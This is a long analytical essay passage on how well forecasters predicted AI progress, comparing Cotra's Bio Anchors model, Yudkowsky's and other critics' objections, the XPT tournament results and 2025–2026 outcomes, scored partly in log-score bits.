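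One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a long online dispute from December 2025, tried to infer a date from Yudkowsky's other statements, including the Caplan bet and a December 2022 remark that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they would start around September 2028. The participant inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for the same thing would have been about 2056. By these estimates, Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's if such AI arrives before 2037, which the participant thought about 55% likely. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

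He can fairly object to being scored on half-serious remarks. But those remarks then can't count in his favor either, so he gets credit only for the general direction of his forecast.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The XPT provides much better records, because its participants gave dated probabilities under fixed rules from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those concerned AI test results: the three benchmarks discussed earlier (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

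Across all four, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave it 24.6%. The progress surprised both groups, but the experts reached their figure from public information a few months before ChatGPT, so it is wrong to claim that nobody could have expected it.

It's less clear that the experts gave those higher probabilities because they had understood the evidence better. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where less came. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with the results:

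| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would make their forecasts more accurate when a field speeds up than when it stalls. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts' 24.6% was recorded at the time, so it still counts against the claim that "nobody could have known", but it is weaker evidence of what a careful reading of the facts would have supported.

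A mechanical rule can supply a dissenting forecast that is in some ways better than a person's, because a reviewer can check exactly what went into it. The institute tried two rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The overall result doesn't show how well the trend rule did on AI. A reviewer who wants to know whether a particular AI result was foreseeable could apply the trend rule to that question alone, using data up to October 2022. If its forecast came close, forecasters had a simple method that would have worked.

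### The Olympiad gold medal

The superforecasters' 2.3% seems at first to conflict with another figure from the same tournament. Participants also named the years by which they thought gold was 5% likely, 25% likely and so on, and the superforecasters' median year for 5% was 2025. So half of them gave gold at least a 5% chance by the end of 2025, and the group's average must have been at least 2.5% even if everyone else said zero.

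The most likely explanation is that the 2.3% was a forecast for a narrower question, such as whether the first gold would come in 2025 itself, or whether it would come by July. One participant in the 2025 dispute cited a third figure, 1%, but another looked for its source and found only the 5% figure. These differences matter because a 5% forecast scores 1.1 bits better than a 2.3% forecast on the log score.

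In a debate in late 2021 about how abruptly AI would advance, Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Their disagreement became known as the Olympiad bet. The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, or one bit of evidence, which is too little to settle much. The superforecasters' two estimates, 2.3% and 5%, differ by slightly more than that. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold unlikely, but they gave it a higher probability than the superforecasters did, months earlier and with less evidence.

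The outcome also depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the one hard problem in 2025 was exceptionally hard, and the rest were easy to medium. AI systems earned gold by solving the easier ones, and other systems could already solve problems at about that level. With a more even spread of difficulty, the same systems might have missed gold, and the forecasters who said 2% would have looked wise. Two informed people and a panel of experts had independently given probabilities three to seven times higher. Their forecasts are good evidence that 2% was too low, but they do little to show that anyone should have expected the gold medal.

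### The price of the largest training run

Cotra was the dissenter on training budgets. Her 2020 report projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the median XPT superforecaster expected $35 million for 2024, $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050.

The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was out of date almost as soon as they gave it. By one Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost roughly $500 million. Cotra's number for 2025 was about twice that estimate. The superforecasters' path from $35 million to $100 million implies about $42 million for 2025, or about a twelfth of the estimate.

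Cotra's early forecasts were less impressive. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021, whereas GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. The comparison is a little unfair to her because her figures included unreleased models, which she thought might be several times larger than any public one. In 2022 she became somewhat less confident in her forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025, which turned out fairly well.

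The superforecasters' median is partly excusable, because they answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before anyone outside the company knew much about GPT-4. Their range is harder to defend. Even at the high end, they put the largest training run of 2025 at about $70 million and expected spending to take more than six years to double after that. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. A company could spread that over many experiments, so the investment didn't prove that a $500 million run was coming. But it did show that the money existed, and a range that stopped at $70 million excluded the possibility that a company would spend much of it on a single run.

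This is about the clearest foreseeable miss in the record of AI forecasts. Two years earlier, there was a public forecast with a number and a date. It was accurate to within a factor of two or so, and the investment news supported it. The case also shows why a reviewer should give credit for each input separately. Cotra was much closer than the crowd on spending but much too low on algorithms, and readers would miss both facts if the reviewer only judged whether she was "right" overall.

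### When almost everyone misses

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. According to Todd (2026), superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

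| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that the best AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
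| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected more progress on both benchmarks than most people did. He also graded the accuracy of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion by then. Overall, progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

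The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". A reviewer would need the early tail of the survey answers, not just the median, to tell how many of the researchers would have agreed with Schmidt.

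"Almost everyone" needs some qualification. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, and they were right. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. At least one large group also did well on FrontierMath, which Todd got badly wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent to the AI Digest survey, answering around the end of 2024, was basically right about the score a year later, which Todd puts at 40%. The median of those several hundred forecasts for the end of 2025 was higher than the forecast Todd made eight months later for the end of 2026.

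It is tempting to treat a widely shared miss as proof that nobody could have done better. That would be reasonable if the forecasters had made independent errors, but they rarely do. If n forecasters' errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The XPT had 80 superforecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, they were worth about nine independent people, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. Eighty people missing together may therefore say little more about the evidence than two people missing together.

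The errors could be correlated because the forecasters all had the same misleading evidence. Todd gives an example from early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable, and a reviewer shouldn't put much blame on him or others who did the same.

Misses caused by shared habits are different, because better reasoning about the same evidence would have helped. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points expects a score of 10% to rise to 12% and then 14%, while someone who thinks in ratios expects 20% and then 40%. (Ratios stop working near the top, since no score can double from 60%, and odds work better there.) Todd had corrected this mistake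 by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone could have learned to think in ratios earlier from the published scores of older benchmarks, so such misses were foreseeable however many people made them.

The third possibility is herding, in which people move their stated forecasts towards everyone else's. The XPT offers some evidence against the simplest version. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. People who resist persuasion like this are probably not just copying each other. But both groups may have started with the same sense of which forecasts sound respectable, and arguing with each other wouldn't have exposed that.

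Comparing people who had different evidence can help separate these explanations. If the public evidence was misleading, people inside AI companies should have made better forecasts, and company leaders did. But those leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress regardless of the evidence, so their success in a period of fast progress is hard to interpret. Herding would create a gap between what people published and what they believed.

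### Dissent kept private

Some evidence of such a gap came out in December 2025, after Yudkowsky publicly asked for help checking his opinion of Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that the foundation had settled on a median estimate of about 30 years to advanced AI and a low chance of disaster, had let those beliefs control its funding, and had promoted them over saner ones. He already knew that the foundation tolerated internal disagreement and wasn't impressed by that. He wanted to know if anyone with shorter timelines had held real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

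The replies show that shorter timelines were common in private. One was from someone who ran an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Each participant drew a curve of the probability of artificial general intelligence over time, without seeing the others' curves. The eight curves crossed 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034 (three curves), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight crossed at least 15 years before 2050, the year Cotra gave three years later.

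These are dated probabilities, and nobody could see anyone else's answer, so people in the room probably didn't follow one another. But their owner published them only in 2025, as forecasts that had held up well. If other groups did similar exercises and got later dates, they had less reason to go back and look for their results.

Another participant in Yudkowsky's thread recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. The participant was writing seven years later and named no one. If the recollection is accurate, expert opinion in 2020 was less relaxed than the public record suggested, partly because some people deliberately kept their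 views private.

In November 2021, Karnofsky published an estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. In his defence, he wrote in a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he knew of very few people who had contradicted his earlier numbers with comparably specific and more accurate ones. He credited Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, with a comment that he now considers more correct than his own side of the exchange.

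This defence is decent for an outside reader of the published literature but weaker for Open Philanthropy itself. Several replies describe people close to the foundation who expected powerful AI within ten to twenty years, so its staff could have asked for their reasons even if the public couldn't. Kokotajlo also recalls adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet until they seemed right to him and getting a median of about 2030. His memory of the number may have shifted, but in 2021 he also wrote a short summary of the case for timelines under ten years, which readers can check.

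### A report that came out after ChatGPT

Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which implied much earlier dates than Bio Anchors, is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT's release. A suspicious reader might conclude that the foundation held it back until short timelines became respectable.

People who knew the work disagreed. An engineer on the project wrote that the basic model and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, that Davidson had then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and testing the results, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's post also argued that a large, timid organisation doesn't move fast enough to notice that opinion has changed, alter its strategy, tell its staff, revise the report and get it through the communications department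 in two months.

This is fairly convincing, and the spreadsheet's file history could confirm it. It means that Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had used her own framework to reach different dates in 2021. He didn't disagree publicly before the outcome, and would get no credit under Bezemer's third criterion. But for a reviewer asking what the evidence supported, a private spreadsheet from 2021 is better than a public essay from 2023, because Davidson could not have been reacting to ChatGPT when he built it.

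The same reply accepted Yudkowsky's description of the foundation's overall view in 2020 as a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but said those beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research. Almost everyone preferred to act on the possibility of shorter timelines, it said, because they had more influence in that case. Another participant supported this with a 2016 document in which Karnofsky wrote that a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 was important to his decision to prioritise the field so highly. This document is the best evidence for Open Philanthropy's side because it predates the argument.

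Yudkowsky had argued in advance that conceding a 10% chance was no defense. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who talks over someone directing people to the lifeboats to announce that there may be a 10% chance of sinking within the week. Karnofsky answered that predicting and deciding are different skills. A trader can hedge sensibly without a precise forecast of the share price, and he thought a 10–50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines, who often wanted to spend faster and neglect policy, would in many cases have been worse.

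They may both be right, because they are judging different things. A foundation can act well on a forecast whose median is decades out if it takes the early tail seriously, but acting well does not justify the median.

### Prizes for disagreement

Yudkowsky also complained that Open Philanthropy invited dissent and then rewarded only one kind. In March 2023 it launched a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, which it called the best recent challenge to its worldview. According to Yudkowsky, all the money predictably went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, while the foundation's own staff later moved in the opposite direction.

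When the results came out, a member of staff said it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges wanted the best challenges to their view. This doesn't really explain why the winners were more sceptical rather than less. The judges' own probabilities for artificial general intelligence by 2043 ran from about 10% to 45%, so an essay arguing for 80% would have challenged them about as much as one arguing for 3%. Hobbhahn entered his case for shorter timelines than Bio Anchors and won nothing.

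Still, the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of all six winners arguing for less urgency would have been about 2% if half of the good entries had argued for less and half for more, but 53% if nine-tenths had argued for less. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 135 entries argued each way. By one entrant's count, five of the six winners were about risk and only one was about dates, so the contest is very little evidence of how the foundation treated dissent on timelines. The judges also said that they did not endorse every winning argument and had sometimes rewarded an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected.

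Yudkowsky went further and suggested that the XPT superforecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted. The main reply was that Open Philanthropy had publicly forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, so forecasters who wanted to please it were unlikely to say $35 million. Forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned separately were also far too low. Open Philanthropy says it did not specifically fund the tournament, which ended in October 2022, although that December it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

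The timing doesn't rule out hopes of future money, but no one has produced evidence that such hopes affected a forecast. A simpler explanation is that most people in 2022, including very good forecasters with no stake in the argument, expected AI to keep improving at about the pace they were used to.

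## Whether the dissenters were right for the right reasons

Suppose someone in 2020 predicted powerful AI by 2030 because they expected engineers to scan a human brain and copy it neuron by neuron. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 but comes from larger language models, their date will be right, but their forecast won't show that other people should have expected that date, because brain scanning had nothing to do with the result.

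A reviewer therefore has to grade a dissenter's mechanism (their account of what would cause the outcome) separately from the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Mechanism | What a reviewer can infer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The outcome was probably foreseeable, if the dissenter relied on public information | Cotra on training budgets, which she expected to keep growing fast |
| Right | Wrong | Very little about whether the outcome was foreseeable | The brain-scanning forecaster |
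| Wrong | Right | Part of the process was foreseeable, but something else mattered too | Cotra on dates: computation drove progress, as she expected, but her date was probably too late |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little from one person; if many informed people made the same mistake, the evidence may have been misleading | Someone who expected chips to stop improving by 2023 and AI to stall |

Real dissenters usually give several reasons, some better than others. Four questions help to sort them:

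- Did the dissenter name the input that failed, and say in which direction it would fail?
- Did the mechanism they described actually occur?
- Did it imply anything else that someone can check?
- Would the same argument have looked equally good if the outcome had been different?

The last question helps identify arguments that fit any outcome. For example, "Long-range forecasts are always wrong" would have seemed wise whether AI progress sped up or stalled after 2020, so neither outcome supports it over a rival view.

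The answer to the first question depends on which input failed, and people still disagree about that. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames algorithmic progress. A reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* mainly blames the failure to allow for AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrives. Alexander replies that this feedback has barely begun, and that adding it moved the median date only from 2053 to 2043. He is probably right about the years up to 2025. If AI caused much of the acceleration in 2026, as METR suspects, a critic who warned about this feedback in 2020 will look better in a few years than they do now.

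### Critics who disputed the inputs

Hobbhahn does well on all four questions. He predicted that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, and he gave numbers. The prediction would have been wrong if progress had been slower, but it was faster.

He still underestimated the rate by a lot. Measured in orders of magnitude, his best guess was between a sixth and a third of the way from Cotra's rate to the realised one, and his aggressive scenario was about halfway. He also had two more years of data, as Alexander points out. His success is therefore good evidence that a careful reader could have seen the direction of the error in 2022, but weaker evidence that one could have seen it in 2020.

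The blogger nostalgebraist named the same input, but almost in passing. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his main objection was that Cotra's model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will be able to afford any training run, even one that simulates the whole of evolution.

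This objection doesn't explain the miss, because Cotra's date seems to be too late. If Moore's law had been the weak point, the date would most likely have been too early, since a transformative model would have stayed unaffordable for longer.

The aside was better. In it, nostalgebraist pointed out how little research Cotra had done on algorithmic progress and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander calls nostalgebraist "spiritually correct" for this. But nostalgebraist didn't say whether algorithms would improve faster or slower than Cotra assumed. The advice was to trust her numbers less, which would have been equally good advice if algorithms had improved more slowly. The aside supports the charge that her range for this input was too narrow, but it doesn't show that anyone should have expected 3.0x a year.

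The rate of algorithmic progress also probably wasn't the whole problem. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander relayed the reply that Cotra's model wasn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress, and that sceptics could check this by setting it to an extremely high value. Four years later he blamed this input for ruining the forecast.

Both may be true, because Cotra also capped the total improvement. In her model, better algorithms could cut the training requirement by 2100 by at most 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. A 240-fold improvement in five years would exceed the 100-fold limit.

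The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, illustrates the effect:

- The requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP and can't fall below 3 × 10^31.
- At Cotra's rate for this anchor, a halving every two years, it reaches that floor in 2040. At 3.0x a year, it gets there in 2026.
- On her assumptions about budgets and chip prices, nobody can afford 3 × 10^31 FLOP until the early 2040s.

The median date for this anchor is therefore in the early 2040s at either rate. To get a much earlier date from this part of the model, anyone had to reject the rate and also either the cap or the starting requirement.

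Kokotajlo admired Cotra's framework and thought everybody's timelines should be variations on it. He disagreed mainly with her distribution for the computation that a transformative model would need using 2020 methods, which he thought should be substantially lower. He also worried that this requirement would fall faster than she projected. And he wanted to use her framework to forecast an earlier event, the point after which people could no longer change how AI turned out.

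His worry about the pace was correct. Nobody can yet check his main claim, because nobody has built the system whose requirement is in dispute. The 2025 revision of Davidson's model sharply lowered the requirement, but the revised figure is also a guess, so it shows only that later modelers came to agree with him. His more recent forecasts, in *AI 2027*, have so far proved fairly accurate, which they probably would not have if his picture of AI progress were badly mistaken.

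Yudkowsky also expected AI early, but he dislikes how Kokotajlo arrived at his forecast. He asked why not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters follow, if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he uses models partly to express and refine his intuitions.

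Yudkowsky has a point about the 2030 date, which Kokotajlo recalled only years later. That point matters less for the individual inputs, because a claim that the requirement is lower, or is falling faster, can be wrong regardless of why someone made it. On present evidence, Kokotajlo comes closest of the four critics to being right for the right reasons, though this judgment depends on a requirement that nobody has measured.

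### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky set out his objections in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and a character called OpenPhil. He argued that the arrival date depends on three things:

- how much computation is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much computation they would need at any given level of knowledge

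Of the three, only the amount of computation available follows a trend that anyone can graph. He thought that without the other two, a forecaster can't get a date by extending that graph, however carefully.

His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted supercomputers capable of 10 trillion operations a second by 2010. Moravec thought this would match the human brain and therefore produce human-level AI. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, two years early, but did not produce human-level AI.

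Yudkowsky also compared computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently. If so, using several biological estimates with wide ranges wouldn't help, because all of them would measure the wrong thing.

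Karnofsky answered, as quoted in *Biological Anchors*, that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, if its power use were now approaching the brain's, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation did meet those conditions. Larger training runs have since kept producing better models, which mostly supports his view.

The link to biology is weaker. A defender of Bio Anchors in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says that comparisons between natural and artificial systems "kinda sorta" work in a few cases where the answer is known, but admits that the support for this is very small and fragile. In one set of comparisons, by Christiano, the gaps between nature and engineering varied by five orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had good reason to say that the anchors had little support.

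He also tested Cotra's smooth rate of algorithmic progress against history. He argued that halving computing needs every two or three years has an absurd implication: someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players.

Chess data that Christiano posted in response suggest that both sides were partly right. Modern software can match the 1995 computer chess champion with about one-fiftieth of the computation that program used. Modern hardware cuts the cost by far more than 1,000 times, so hardware matters more than software on this measure. But software matters far more for matching a program from 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach that level with any amount of computation. A constant rate therefore describes the cost of repeating old achievements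 fairly well, but is much less informative about reaching new ones.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, offered another defence of computation as a guide, arguing that researchers with more computation can run more experiments and tend to favour methods that use it well. If new methods usually appear soon after the hardware that suits them, a forecast based on computation can still hold when methods change. This is probably the best reply to Yudkowsky, and it fits the years since 2020 quite well.

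The dialogue also contains several checkable side claims. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a brain, would plateau at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment, because developers kept changing the designs, data and training methods. His guess may have looked partly right for almost three years after GPT-4, since the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models improved little. The steep fall in that loss in 2026 counts against it.

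He did worse on "mixture of experts" designs. He gave them as an example of a technique that could upset the forecast, but said he didn't really expect them to go anywhere. They became one of the larger sources of efficiency. He also said he wouldn't have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising, because he didn't want to bring AI closer. That is a respectable reason for silence, but it means his record leaves out any technical ideas he believed in.

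Yudkowsky's best checkable statement was conditional. He wrote that even a fairly small change, well within deep learning, would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it more than halved costs in two years. At 3.0x a year, costs fall ninefold in two years. So Alexander's observation that no new paradigm arrived doesn't refute the argument, because Yudkowsky had said a smaller change would be enough. But he never said how likely such a change was, which made his statement easier to get right than a prediction.

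### What he deserves credit for

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Yudkowsky for reasoning that AI would come before 2050 by one route or another. Either deep learning would pay off quickly, as it seems to have done, and AI would come early, or researchers would spend the intervening decades looking for something better and would probably find it.

This is a good way to reason under uncertainty, because someone can be fairly sure of an outcome without being sure of any particular route to it. Cotra's model gave about a 17% chance that a transformative training run would be affordable by 2036. Suppose there was also an independent 20% chance that a new method would bring transformative AI by then. The chance of at least one is

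1 − (0.83 × 0.80) = 34%

which is double the original figure. Anyone could have done this sum in 2020, and there was good reason to include the extra term, since deep learning had itself displaced other methods only about a decade earlier.

*Biological Anchors* discusses the objection that paradigm shifts can also cause delays. Deep learning might never have produced transformative AI, and its successor might have taken a century to find or needed far more computation. Moravec's date was too early partly because he didn't foresee that the next paradigm would need huge training runs. In the calculation above, adding a second route can only raise the total, but the total is no more reliable than the 17% it starts from. If deep learning had been a dead end, the right starting figure would have been close to zero.

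Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge moves AI development away from blind search, like evolution's, and towards the efficiency of a single brain learning, so the compute required should fall on balance. He called this a clever argument for people who insisted on biological anchors, and said he didn't think about the question that way himself.

Yudkowsky wrote that if AI arrived in 2040, it would be by an unknown route, and that if it arrived in 2025 by a known one, Cotra's model would have been wrong anyway. His argument allowed for both routes, but it would still have been wrong if AI had stalled in 2022 and stayed stalled until the 2050s. So the outcome can support what he said about the date, but hardly what he said about the route, because either route was consistent with his argument.

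Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and he owned a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005". *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* collects more predictions that it considers dramatic and overconfident, while acknowledging that the list is cherry-picked. Someone who always expects technology to arrive early will be right whenever it does. Yudkowsky accepts that he was wrong as a teenager but says his argument has changed, and the 2021 argument should still be judged on its content.

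The LessWrong reply to Alexander argues more simply that Cotra's forecast was bad, Yudkowsky's was much better, and perhaps nothing more needs saying. This position has a decent case because accuracy is harder to fake than a good explanation. People can invent a plausible mechanism for almost any forecast and afterwards argue endlessly about which parts of it came true.

The reply also argues that the method was visibly unsound beforehand. Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 FLOP. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, since worms vastly outnumber other animals. Alexander thinks the strange anchors did no harm because the high and low ones cancelled out. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts sensible growth of 2.5%, but whose range has the Second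 Coming at one end and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. Those extremes would give a finance minister good reason to distrust the 2.5% as well.

This is a reasonable ground for distrust, and it was available in 2020. But judging by accuracy alone would mean giving full credit to the brain-scanning forecaster. It would also require two forecasts to compare, and in 2021 Yudkowsky would say only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

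Yudkowsky's own claim is narrower than either of these defences. He argues that Cotra's premises were false and the direction of her error was predictable, which could be true even if no new paradigm had appeared. He thinks the valuable part is knowing where long reports go wrong, since producing them is easy.

In the dialogue, his OpenPhil character objects that he can't call an estimate uninformative and also say that it is predictably too late. He concedes that this is partly fair and separates the two claims. He says that the estimate tells us very little, and that his own view of AI, independently of the estimate, implies that the dates are too late.

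The claim is easier to grade in parts. An uninformative estimate could miss in either direction, so Cotra's date being too late doesn't confirm that it was uninformative. It does support his separate view about direction, but that can earn him little credit, because even complete confidence in the right direction only doubles the probability a coin toss would give it. His essay is fair evidence that a reader in 2021 had reason to move Cotra's dates earlier, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen how fast algorithms would improve, which he never tried to estimate.

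### Counting the credit in bits

The difference between two forecasters' log scores gives the credit a number. A friend of Cotra's, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that she might have given about a 10% chance to artificial general intelligence arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that some people with short timelines might have said 40%. If it arrives in that period, they earn

log₂(0.40 / 0.10) = 2 bits

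over her. If it doesn't, she earns log₂(0.90 / 0.60), or about 0.6 bits, over them. The period has ten years left to run, so nobody has earned either amount yet. Yudkowsky does have his one bit from the Olympiad forecasts, but that was a question about mathematics contests, and his opponent was Christiano, not Cotra.

The same friend objected that comparing medians exaggerates these disagreements. People with medians of 2030 and 2052 can have probabilities for 2036 that differ only by a factor of three or four. Another participant pointed out that a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, and that nobody would call this a "doctrine of death in 2020". MIRI's researchers were also uncertain about early dates, and in 2017 their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability to having no artificial general intelligence by 2035.

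The same measure applies to Cotra's change of mind. Her 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. She has since given roughly 25% and 50% for similar dates, an increase by a factor of about five, or 2.3 bits. However, the newer figures are for a less demanding milestone, and the old ones were for when a training run would be affordable.

The objection is fair to Cotra, but two bits still matter. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparations that are useful only if AI arrives by 2036 should care a great deal whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

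We can also measure in bits how much a critic loses by expecting the wrong mechanism. Suppose the critic's 40% was 30% for a new paradigm and 10% for deep learning, while the forecaster put her whole 10% on deep learning. If AI then arrives early through deep learning, both gave that result 10%, and the critic's two-bit advantage disappears. If the critic had instead put 30% on deep learning and 10% on a new paradigm, they would keep an advantage of 1.6 bits.

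Yudkowsky never published how he divided his probability between current methods and something new. His doubts about scaling up GPT-3 suggest that he gave something new a good share, in which case he deserves less credit for predicting how things turned out than for predicting the date alone. Kokotajlo would keep more of his credit, because he thought current methods needed less computation than Cotra estimated.

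### The crisis that economists did predict

Before 2008, many prominent economists predicted a financial crisis but got its mechanism wrong. INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* contrasts this large, influential group with the few outsiders who had warned about the banks. The prominent economists were worried about America's trade and budget deficits, which China and other countries were financing by buying American government debt. They thought that if those countries sold the debt, the dollar would crash and American interest rates would jump.

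Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018), a review of Adam Tooze's history *Crashed*, compares this with what happened:

| | The predicted crisis | The crisis of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreign governments stop lending to the United States | Banks stop lending to each other |
| Debt at the centre | Public | Private |
| The dollar | Crashes | Surges |
| American interest rates | Rise sharply | Collapse |
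| Main threat to prices | Inflation | Deflation |

The mechanism these economists proposed for a crisis also implied several other things that anyone could check, and in each case the opposite happened. A reviewer who asked only whether they expected a crisis would still count them as successful dissenters.

The economists were right that China was buying enormous amounts of American debt, and Prospect's review treats this as one of the roots of the crisis. The purchases held down long-term interest rates, so investors sought better returns in risky mortgages. But the economists expected the money to leave, when the greater danger was what banks were doing while it stayed.

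The best defence of the economists who warned of a sell-off is that their warnings worked. INET reports that Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, was willing to accept almost any political damage to reassure Beijing, perhaps because so many economists had described what a sell-off would do. If people act on a warning and the predicted event doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. The same could happen with AI if a forecast of early danger led governments to slow development.

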